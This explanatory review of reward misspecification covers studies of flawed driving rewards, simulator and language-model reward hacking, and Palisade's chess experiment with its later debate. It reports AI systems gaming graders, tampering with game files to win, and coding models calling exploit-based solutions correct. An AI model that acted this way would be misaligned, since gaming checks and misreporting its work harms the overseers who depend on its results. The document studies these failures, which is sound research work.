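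Another commenter pointed out that trial and error in the laboratory is fine only if the AI can't break out or behave well just during the test. Even systems as simple as Ofria's organisms, which didn't understand his test, can do the latter.

By December 2025, Shah was head of artificial general intelligence safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he still expected to "see many of the problems in advance". He added that safety techniques developed on weaker systems will have to keep working on systems powerful enough to take over, and that an AI might behave well until it reached that point. He did not think current reward hacking made catastrophe likely, because he expected training on tasks that last a week or a month at most to teach a model to seek reward over similar periods, not to make long-term plans for power. He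 took little comfort from the good behavior of current models either, because they don't yet pose the problems that worry him most, such as supervising a system whose arguments people struggle to follow.

Shah's account of DeepMind, where he works, suggests that correcting a failure can be much harder than noticing it. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the company's Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to running quickly. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly interfere with other requirements, so DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time. When a problem appears after release, the company mostly responds with filters outside the model, which are easier to update. Shah acknowledges that filters can't solve everything. They also come close to what his critics mean by patching symptoms, since a filter can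 block a bad answer without changing the model that produced it.

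## How often experts write flawed reward functions for driving

Every case so far began with an exploit that somebody had noticed. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected published reward functions for self-driving cars, whether or not anything had gone wrong with them, and looked for errors. Estimating a base rate requires a sample like this, which was not selected for known failures.

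A team from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected venues that focus more on driving. They then picked ten arbitrarily and tried to reconstruct each reward function completely. For nine of the ten, they had to write to the authors because the paper left out some part of the problem, such as the discount factor or the conditions that end a trial.

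### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a way of driving instead of an outcome, without a guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
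| Preference order | A crash scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores higher than staying parked even at a drunk teenager's crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loophole | A trained agent behaves badly in a way the reward encourages | 1 example given, none catastrophic |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts the same outcome twice | No count |
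| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent performs well | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

Shaping is the mildest of these faults. For example, one reward function penalizes lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Yann LeCun co-wrote one of the 13 papers with shaping, and its reward function penalizes getting close to other vehicles and overlapping a lane boundary. Knox and colleagues concede that what counts as shaping is subjective, but shaping seems to be normal practice among experts rather than a beginner's mistake.

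The check on preference order is harder to excuse. It compares the total reward for two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. Nobody would choose the certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave it the higher score. (In the tenth paper's simulation, collisions appear to be impossible.)

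One of the seven comes from a 2019 paper on driving through a roundabout. The car earns up to 5 points every tenth of a second, and a collision subtracts 10, as much as the car can earn in 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues calculate a score of about 601 for the drive with the crash and −50 for staying parked until time runs out. Another comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the car earns 1 point for each meter of progress, and total collision damage has a weight of −0.00002. That weight is so small that someone may have mixed up units when writing or describing the reward.

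The count of seven is not exact. One of the papers is about a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world safety standards. Another result depends on an assumption about the parked car's desired speed. The reward penalizes the gap between the car's actual speed and a desired speed, which the agent can raise or lower. Knox and colleagues assume that the desired speed stays at 60 km/h, which gives the parked car −3,711 points. If the agent lowered the desired speed almost to zero, the parked car would get about 2,290 points, compared with 175 for the crash and 550 for a successful trip. The reward would then have a different flaw, because it would give more points for staying parked than for completing the trip.

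### One crash every 110 meters

Two reward functions did score the parked car higher than the car that crashed. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before its average score fell below the parked car's.

One of the two is for crossing an intersection. The agent loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 points for a collision and gains 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, and the time limit is 20 seconds. The totals are then:

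- successful crossing: 1 − (20 × 0.01) = 0.8
- staying parked: −(100 × 0.01) = −1
- crash halfway: −10 − (10 × 0.01) = −10.1

If p is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and staying parked score equally when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. A car that crashes on 16% of its crossings therefore scores better than one that stays still. A crossing is about 20 meters long, so the break-even point is one crash every 110 meters.

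The other reward function breaks even at one crash every 1.02 kilometers. The crash score printed in the appendix doesn't match this result, but recalculating the score from the reward formula confirms the 1.02.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated that a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes roughly once every 2,000 kilometers. The stricter of the two reward functions would allow crashes about 2,000 times as often. To hold a car at the intersection to the drunk teenager's crash rate, the designers would have needed a collision penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10.

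The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reward functions. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police and cover all kinds of road, while these two tasks are short drives in difficult places. Adjusting for these differences would narrow the gap, but crashing on 16% of crossings still seems unacceptable by any reasonable standard.

The low penalties may also have been deliberate. An agent that drives badly and faces a huge penalty for collisions may correctly learn not to move, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that can already drive reasonably well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its proper value as the agent improves. They did not test either method.

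### Thirty people and a four-number reward

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people write reward functions. The participants came from four American research universities, and most were graduate students. Passing a class that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify as an expert, which is a low bar.

The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent had 200 steps and was supposed to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

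A correct reward function gives 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from it. All but one of the participants wrote a more complicated one. In 16 of the 30 submissions (53%), the best policy for the reward was not the best policy for the task, at least when food and water were in opposite corners. This was true for 8 of the 12 participants on the larger grid and 8 of the 18 on the smaller one.

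The usual cause was forgetting that rewards add up. Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was and turned the ratings into numbers. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy for this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though the ranking looks sensible. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 points at every step, around 60 in a trial, and if it leaves to look for food it risks becoming thirsty as well as hungry.

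Another participant explained this trap to the experimenter but submitted a reward that contained it. That reward worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite ones, so someone who tested it only on an easy layout would have found nothing wrong.

Designers usually worked by trial and error. In the experiment, 28 of the 30 participants tried more than one reward function, and 92% of 24 practitioners in a separate survey had designed their latest reward this way. A designer who does this may end up with a reward that suits the algorithm used for testing but works poorly with others, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They found overfitting among 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm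 and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

Their test for overfitting was easy to fail, however. One discarded reward only had to beat the final one by 20,000 points with any of three algorithms, and 20,000 is 2% of the steps in a training run. A separate computer experiment is stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the results, then lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation.

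Three of the authors also worked on the driving study, so the two papers are not fully independent. The driving rewards were for complex tasks with no agreed definition of success, which might excuse their designers. But the grid task had a precise definition of success, and about half of the participants still got the reward function wrong.

### Flawed rewards and exploited rewards

A reward function is flawed if it gives some worse behavior a higher score than a better one. It has been exploited only when a trained agent actually behaves in the worse way because of that score. The two rates are related:

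share of projects with an exploit = share with a flaw × share of flawed rewards that an agent exploits

Knox and colleagues measured the share of reward functions with a flaw, which for some kinds of error was close to 100%. The share with an exploit can't be higher than the share with a flaw, but a limit that high rules out very little. They saw no "blatantly catastrophic" loopholes in the driving papers. Their one example of a learned loophole is the racing game agent, which kept to the middle of the track because its reward encouraged this, although the fastest line lay elsewhere. The true number may be higher, because in most of the closely examined papers with reward shaping, the researchers did not compare agents by total reward. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because the reward penalized crashing too little.

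The crash flaw can go unexploited because all nine reward functions give their highest score to a successful trip. An agent that can reach its destination safely has no reason to crash halfway. In the roundabout example, doing so would get it 601 points instead of 1,225, but most of that difference is the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. By the same calculation, an agent that crashed just as it arrived would still get 1,214 points, so it would gain very little by braking.

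Reward functions can also be dangerous when the car has no safe way to complete its trip. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car stuck behind an obstacle. It loses points for making no progress, and if it waits long enough, the loss exceeds the penalty for driving into the obstacle. In one of the nine reward functions, the penalty for running out of time is 50 points, the same as for a collision.

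Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, and they suspect that trial and error is the reason. If an agent had done something outrageous during development, its designers would have noticed and changed the reward. This supports the skeptics' claim that people fix the exploits they see. But trial and error removes only the flaws that a particular agent finds during testing, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they tested. A more capable agent may also find flaws that a weaker one missed.

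### Whether the rates have changed

Later work on driving describes similar errors without repeating the count. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the reward functions they reviewed added up terms for goals such as safety and progress without specifying which should take priority when they conflicted. Nine ignored passenger comfort. But at least five of the papers they cite were already among Knox and colleagues' 19, so the review is not an independent sample.

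*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA. It lists sparse rewards, the usual reason for shaping, among the field's persistent challenges. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes deriving each term of a reward from stated objectives instead of from intermediate behaviors, but still lists reward hacking and misalignment with people's preferences as recurring failure modes. Neither paper shows whether a driving reward written today is more or less likely to fail the checks than one from 2019.

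More recent counts cover automatic graders, the programs that decide whether an AI system has completed a task. Developers can use a grader's verdict as a reward, and a grader can be wrong in much the same way as a reward function. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) requires that a system pass if and only if it has succeeded at the task. *Veritas* (2026) tested official graders on specially written answers and confirmed errors in 27 of 82 tasks in one benchmark, 57 of 146 in another and 36 of 106 in a third, where the grader gave full marks to the correct solution with a piece removed. A fourth benchmark had errors in only 6 of 66 tasks. Most of the errors made the graders too lenient.

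An agent can't exploit every error of this kind. A grader that is too strict, for example, doesn't give the agent a way to pass without doing the task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checked a sample of failing verdicts in five benchmarks and found that 15.3% were wrong, because the grader rejected acceptable work or the task was broken.

A lenient grader may do little harm if its errors are random. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a simple model in which training works if good answers pass more often than bad ones. Errors that always favor the same bad answer are more dangerous because training can reinforce that answer. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), frontier models could game 16% of 1,968 tasks.

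The grader figures in these four benchmarks, from 9% to 39%, are lower than most of the driving figures. This isn't evidence of improvement, because a benchmark task usually has a checkable answer, while a driving reward has to weigh safety against speed, comfort and the law. The newer figures show that flawed specifications remain common in work that other researchers rely on.

### The skeptics' reply

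Knox and colleagues agree with the skeptics that the designer is at fault. They even consider the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" unfair to the agent. Many of the errors were avoidable, since anyone with the reward function and a few assumptions about the route can compare the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked.

The skeptics' case is weaker if "designer error" means a rare lapse. Specialists wrote the driving rewards and published them in respected venues. If seven of nine rewards contain the same avoidable error, hiring competent designers won't prevent it, but a routine check might.

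Some of the difficulty would remain even then. When Knox and colleagues tried to write a reward for progress, they started with the share of the route completed. This gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though they would much rather use the second. A better measure might depend on why the passenger is traveling, information the car usually lacks. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, including the risk of death, for which the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. But they leave writing a driving reward that passes all their checks to future work.

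A skeptic can answer that research code is not held to production standards. Researchers wrote these papers to show that an algorithm could learn to drive, often in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody. A company about to put a car on the road would have more reason to check its reward function and more people to do it. The objection is fair against applying the academic rate to commercial products, since neither Knox and colleagues nor Booth and colleagues audited any company's reward functions.

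Still, the measures used for cars on real roads also have flaws. California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Safety drivers can improve this figure by intervening less often, which may cause more collisions. Production standards also require a way to check a reward before anyone relies on it. In the research literature, Abouelazm and colleagues found only one general procedure for this, the eight manual checks from 2021, and they considered some impractical for a task as complex as driving.

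## What stronger agents do with a flawed reward in simulators

The driving papers show how often experts write a flawed reward, but not how often an agent exploits one or whether a better agent is more likely to. To find out, researchers have to choose the flaw first, then compare agents on both the proxy and the true objective. Simulators suit this because researchers can write both into the program and compute them for every run.

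### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) note that researchers had often observed reward hacking but had not studied it systematically. They built four environments and wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for them. Some give a goal too little weight, some replace it with a related quantity, and one covers only part of the road.

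| Environment | True objective | Flaws for which stronger agents did worse | Flaws for which they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Short commutes and gentle driving | Lane changes cost too little; speed replaces commute time; speed counts only near a merge | Acceleration costs too little |
| Epidemic response | A balance of health, economic and political costs | Political cost left out | Health counts too little |
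| Glucose control for a diabetic patient | Low cost, including treatment | Health risk replaces cost | None tested |
| Atari game (Riverraid) | A high score with smooth movement | None | Smoothness counts too little; a needless penalty for shooting |

The experiments varied four things that make an agent more capable: the size of its neural network, how finely it can control its actions, how clearly it observes its surroundings, and how long it trains. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In all of those five except glucose control, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed some threshold.

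In one of the traffic cases, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the agent drives some of them while simulated human drivers control the rest. The designer wants short commutes and uses the average speed of all the cars as a proxy, which seems nearly equivalent because faster cars arrive sooner. Agents with small networks learned to merge, but those with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and block it, so that highway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars.

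Some invented numbers explain why blocking the ramp pays. Suppose there are 20 cars on a 600-meter stretch, 18 on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, everyone slows to 20 meters per second and takes 30 seconds. If they stay put, the highway cars travel at 30 meters per second and take 20 seconds, but the ramp cars are still waiting when the trial ends after 300 seconds. The averages are then:

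- merging: a speed of 20 meters per second and a commute of 30 seconds
- blocking: a speed of (18 × 30 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 27 meters per second and a commute of (18 × 20 + 2 × 300) / 20 = 48 seconds

A stopped car has a speed of zero however long it waits, so it can't reduce the average speed by more than its own share, but its commute gets longer every second. Average speed is therefore a reasonable proxy for commute time as long as every car keeps moving, but a poor one once an agent learns that it can leave some cars stopped.

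Krakovna and colleagues warned about this situation in 2020. Rewarding short commutes directly would be a trivial fix, as a skeptic can fairly point out, but a designer who had tested only the small network would have seen cars merging normally and had no reason to change the reward.

The sharp drops also bear on Rohin Shah's expectation that AI systems will fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, because the weaker agents in these cases gave little warning. How sudden a drop looks depends partly on how many network sizes the researchers tried, and testing more sizes in between might have revealed some intermediate failures.

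Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies themselves to study hacking, so five out of nine is not a base rate. In one of the other four cases, the reward gave too little weight to health, which is clearly a designer error, yet stronger agents did no worse with it.

### How often further optimization backfires

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues generated flawed rewards at random instead of writing them by hand. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that training on a proxy reward first improves the true reward and then reduces it.

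The environments were small artificial worlds: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, branching trees, and worlds in which chance determines where each action leads. For each world, the researchers drew two random reward functions. They treated one as the true reward and mixed in the other to make ten proxies:

proxy = (1 − w) × true reward + w × unrelated reward

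The proxy is almost perfect when w is near 0 and unrelated to the goal when w = 1. The researchers then varied how strongly the agent optimized the proxy, from nearly random behavior to the best policy for that proxy.

In 19.3% of 30,400 results, the true reward rose at first and then fell. That figure includes falls of any size, and small falls were much more common than large ones. The results are not independent, because each run tested ten related proxies. The other 80.7% were not all successes, because an agent whose true reward levelled off at a mediocre value without declining would be counted among them.

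A share of about one in five is too low to support a rule that stronger optimization of a flawed reward makes things worse. Anyone who infers a general law of AI from the master list has to accept that the law failed for most proxies in the broadest experiment to test it.

One in five is high for a developer who has to rely on the result. If a company trains ten systems on ten flawed rewards, each with an independent 19.3% chance of a fall in true reward, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.807¹⁰, or about 88%. The company can't tell from the training scores which systems are affected, because the proxy reward keeps rising whether the true reward rises or falls.

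Real projects may have a lower or higher rate, because designers choose proxies related to their goal, whereas some of the random proxies were almost unrelated to it. The experiment does offer some evidence about whether the effect is limited to toy environments, since Karwowski and colleagues found no significant relation between the number of states in a world and the size of the fall. But even the larger worlds in the main experiment had only a few hundred states, so this is weak evidence about a city's traffic. Falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and slightly larger for agents that gave more weight to the distant future.

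### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. One can describe any policy by listing how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. The list is a point in a space with one axis for every combination of state and action. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies:

J = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a)

Here η(s, a) is the discounted frequency of action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for it. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies, the one in which the reward rises fastest. The policies an agent can carry out fill a region with flat sides, because frequencies can't be negative and must obey the rules of the environment.

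A two-dimensional example shows how raising a proxy reward can lower the true reward. Suppose the proxy increases fastest due north on a map and the true reward increases fastest 60 degrees east of north. Each meter north adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. After 100 meters, the agent reaches a wall that runs 60 degrees west of north. It can now raise the proxy only by following the wall, where each meter adds 0.5 to the proxy but subtracts 0.5 from the true reward. After another 60 meters, the proxy has risen from 100 to 130 and the true reward has fallen from 50 to 20.

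If the true reward had pointed only 20 degrees east of north, following the wall would still have increased it, by about 0.17 per meter. This is why the true reward falls less often with better proxies, and why many flawed proxies do no harm. An agent in a realistic problem meets many walls. On an idealized path that always climbs as steeply as possible, each new stretch gains proxy reward no faster than the one before, and the risk of moving against the true reward grows. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to roughly follow such a path. On this account, the danger is greatest late in training, when the proxy is improving slowly and a developer might still be pursuing small gains.

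The geometry also suggests a remedy, which is to stop training before the path turns too far. The designer estimates the largest possible angle α between the proxy and the true reward, and stops as soon as

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin(α) × size of the proxy reward

On the map, the size of the proxy reward is 1. For an angle of 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87. Training continues while going north, which gains 1 per meter, but stops at the wall, because following it gains only 0.5 per meter. For an angle of 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34, so training continues along the wall, as it should.

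This rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also lost true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in the random worlds to 44% in the cliff worlds, where a quarter of the cases lost more than 71%. The losses are large because the rule guards against every true reward that lies within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising. The designer also has to estimate the angle, perhaps by having experts judge a sample of behavior. If the estimate is too low, the true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule.

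### Language models of different sizes

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against a reward model, a second model trained to predict the scores of a "gold standard" judge. According to Karwowski and colleagues, true quality rose and then fell, though less steeply when the reward model was larger or had more training data. Experiments with newer models in 2025 and 2026 don't support a simple rule that larger models exploit a flawed reward more.

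Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on programming problems using a grader with three deliberate weaknesses. A second, complete grader measured whether the programs worked, but its scores were never used in training. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the flawed grader rose to 86%, while the true pass rate peaked at 49% after about 100 training steps and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the model's solutions were hacks.

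The model's written reasoning changed during training. In one example, it solved a sorting problem honestly at step 20. At step 40, it used an exploit and described the result as correct, and at step 140 it used the same exploit while noting that this did not solve the problem. When the researchers closed some of the weaknesses, models switched to the remaining ones. Rewarding real success suppressed the hacking, but it quickly returned when the researchers restored the flawed reward.

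A direct comparison of sizes comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to look at an image and a question and decide whether it was safe to answer. The simplest reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favored refusing. The share of responses that a judge classed as hacking fell steadily with size:

| Parameters | Hacking rate |
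|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

The judge was a larger model from the same family, so these rates depend on its ratings. Reinforcement learning still made the largest trained model worse, with the judge rating 54.9% of its responses below those it gave before training. In several settings, hacking was more common among responses whose reward had gone up than among all responses, which suggests that training created new failures as well as leaving old ones in place.

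The effect of size may depend on how much skill an exploit requires. A larger model would have an advantage in finding a way to fool a code grader, which takes a good deal of programming knowledge, but not in finding that it can refuse to answer, which any model can do. If so, no single curve relates capability to hacking. This would fit Krakovna and colleagues' argument, which concerned flaws that only a complicated sequence of actions can exploit. Beigi and colleagues noticed that larger models trained on flawed rewards began to reason explicitly about the reward and how to satisfy it.

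Other choices mattered as much as size. Yao and colleagues tried an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 point for anything else. Hacking rates were 67–68% across the sizes they tested with one common training algorithm, RLOO, and 48–53% with another, GRPO. With a third, DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 45.5% for the 8-billion one. A better reward helped more reliably. Checking responses for keywords from a reference answer cut the largest model's hacking rate to 11.9% and improved its responses on average, though 26.4% of them still got worse. But adding a second keyword check, meant to confirm that the model had used the image, raised the smallest model's rate from 25.5% to 27.7%.

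The amount of training has a more consistent effect than size. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1-Zero, a relative of V3 with much more reinforcement learning. On the same tasks, V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls this strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and hacking. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it only suggestive, which seems right for a single pair of models. The survey also declines to infer an effect of size from rates measured on different models and tasks.

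The pattern is clearer within a single training run. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a fake reward that models could exploit by using the word "absolutely". Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering exploited it sooner than models that didn't, but both ended up near the maximum reward. A weaker learner may therefore only need more time to exploit the same flaw.

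### The objection that experimenters planted the flaws

A skeptic can object that in most of these experiments the researchers planted the flaw deliberately. If someone hides an exploit in a grader and an agent finds it, the result shows that the agent is good at searching but is little evidence about ordinary projects. The objection is strongest against the reward for one exact refusal phrase, since a company seems unlikely to train a product on it.

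Deliberately planting a flaw in the reward lets researchers compare how different agents respond to it, though they need other evidence to learn how often such flaws occur by accident. Pan and colleagues could learn what a larger network does with a flawed reward only by giving the same reward to a smaller one. They could also report four flaws that did no such harm, which nobody would have submitted to the master list. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts a set of simple grid puzzles from 2017 to language models for a similar reason, noting that researchers lack controlled environments in which they can reliably reproduce reward hacking.

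Evidence about how often flaws occur has to come from elsewhere. The driving papers provide some, as do Booth and colleagues. About half of the participants they observed wrote a faulty reward without prompting. One can't simply multiply those rates by the 19.3% from the random worlds, because people's mistakes may be easier or harder to exploit than random ones.

Some experiments avoid the objection because nobody deliberately put a flaw in the reward. When developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, they are trying to make it accurate, so its flaws are unintended. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), test scores improved for about 2,100 training steps with such a reward model and then declined. The paper lists reward hacking and overfitting as possible causes.

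*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in clinical counseling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Habits the reward model favored spread to most responses and even to the trained model's private reasoning, which the reward model did not score.

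As a remedy, the researchers had a language model read samples of the responses during training and write penalties for undesirable habits that seemed to be earning reward. This allowed longer training and improved benchmark performance. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. As the skeptics say, developers could correct these exploits once they noticed them, but retraining on the known exploits did not remove the need for continued monitoring.

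## Whether the chess experiment shows a fault in the model or in the instructions

People usually give a language model its objective in ordinary words instead of writing a reward function. A badly worded request is therefore another kind of designer error, and a skeptic can blame the request for whatever the model does. Skeptics have made this argument in particular detail about an experiment in which language models tampered with a game of chess.

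### The experiment

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents and briefs policymakers about them, published the experiment in February 2025. The paper is *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, by Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, which they learn to do largely through reinforcement learning. Palisade expected them to pursue goals more relentlessly than earlier models.

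The models had to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. They entered their moves through a shell, a text interface for giving commands to a computer, which also let them reach the files that ran the game. The instructions told the models to "win against a powerful chess engine" but did not specify that they had to win by playing chess. They also explained how to submit a move and invited the models to look around first.

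TechSpot lists the seven models: OpenAI's o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each. According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "chess"*, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Fortune (2025) describes the cheating as overwriting parts of the game or using Stockfish itself to choose moves.

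López points out in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that only o1-preview won by breaking the rules. It did so in 6% of its games, or about one in six of its attempts to do so. TIME reported that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried such tricks only when researchers prompted them by saying that normal play would not work.

Palisade Research later repeated the experiment with o3, a newer OpenAI model, and found a larger effect. The paper's revised abstract lists o3 and DeepSeek R1 as models that often hack the game by default. Palisade says in its summary that the original model was o1, but Jeffrey Ladish, a co-author, has said that o1 never tampered with the game and that o1-preview did.

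Unlike most entries on the master list, the experiment comes with rates. Even if "hundreds" meant only 200 games, the margin of error on the 37% would be about 7 percentage points, so the behavior was not a chance result. The rates don't explain why it happened. In one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". This suggests that the model could tell the difference between winning and winning fairly, but it is also an accurate reading of the instructions.

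### The landscapers

The experiment came up again in the comments on Palisade's appeal for donations for 2026. A commenter, 1a3orn, asked whether it had found bad behavior at all, or whether Palisade had given models an ambiguous task and interpreted the result in the most hostile way. 1a3orn argued that to most people, hacking a chess game means getting into files one isn't supposed to reach, breaking a security measure, and gaining an advantage that isn't allowed in that setting. Palisade gave the models access to the files, put no security around them, and mentioned no tournament or test of chess skill.

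Editing a saved game is also harmless in many situations. A programmer might do it to check that Stockfish resigns when it should, and a player might do it to practice finishing off a won position. 1a3orn imagined locking Ladish in a room that opened only when he defeated a chess engine. If Ladish edited the game to get out, it would be unfair to tell everyone that he cheats.

In 1a3orn's main analogy, a homeowner waves at an area full of fallen branches and asks landscapers to clear up the mess. In one version, the area also contains a spotless white gazebo, and the landscapers demolish it along with the branches. That is a good reason not to hire them again, because they missed something a competent landscaper would have understood. In the other version, the homeowner has made an unlabeled sculpture by sticking branches into the ground, and the landscapers clear that away too. This shows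 only that the homeowner gives poor instructions.

Anyone can produce more cases like the sculpture by giving worse instructions, so 1a3orn thinks researchers would learn little about the system even from many such cases. An experiment is informative about a model only if the instructions were good enough for a competent listener, and 1a3orn thinks the chess instructions were not.

The objection matters because the paper draws a conclusion about the models. It argues that cheating at chess is a problem, even if most people would cheat too, because AI systems should be trustworthy. That conclusion doesn't follow if the instructions were to blame.

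### The reply about the boat

Another commenter replied that nobody had ever applied this standard to specification gaming. When an agent in a boat race circled for points, the finding was that its reward was misspecified, and nobody asked whether the agent was malicious. Researchers study such cases because people can't fully state what they want from AI systems, a difficulty that also arises in management, trade and law.

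On this view, the chess experiment is interesting because its instructions were about as bad as they have to be for current models to misbehave. The commenter estimated that instructions have to be "reasonably bad" for this to happen. A careless user can easily trigger specification gaming, but preventing it on most low-stakes tasks doesn't take enormous effort.

The comparison with the boat is incomplete because the boat agent had only the score to go on and could not have understood what OpenAI wanted. A language model has learned from human writing what chess is and what people usually mean when they ask someone to win at it, so it is fair to compare its behavior with what a competent listener would have done. If the model falls short of that standard, it has a fault that the boat agent could not have had.

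Ladish defended the experiment by arguing that chess has well-known rules and that most of the models kept to them under the same instructions. 1a3orn replied to the first point that the rules of chess are the same everywhere, so they can't show whether a particular task is a game of chess or a puzzle that involves one.

The second point is harder to answer, because vague wording alone can't explain why some models tampered with the game and others didn't. The models that played honestly may not have thought of tampering. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat after the researchers gave them a hint, so they were capable of trying, although the hint may have given them the idea.

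Commenters also disagreed about whether the setup was too contrived. One asked why anyone would have a language model play chess like this. Another had seen people tell coding agents to keep working until failing tests passed, which is a similar instruction. The chess game is artificial, but people often ask for a result without specifying how to get it.

### Where the two sides converged

The disagreement narrowed. 1a3orn removed malice from the landscaper argument, so it required only a problem with receiving instructions that would plausibly cause trouble later. The commenter who had brought up the boat found this version much easier to follow and conceded that some press coverage had exaggerated the result. Ladish accepted that the experiment was somewhat ambiguous and that editing a game file isn't always cheating, while 1a3orn accepted that the circumstances did not clearly permit the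 edit.

Ladish also agreed that "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something under some conditions, are not enough to explain why it does so. He expects that someone who searches hard enough can find a prompt that elicits almost any behavior of limited complexity. Readers are therefore right to be skeptical of a result when they don't know how much searching produced it.

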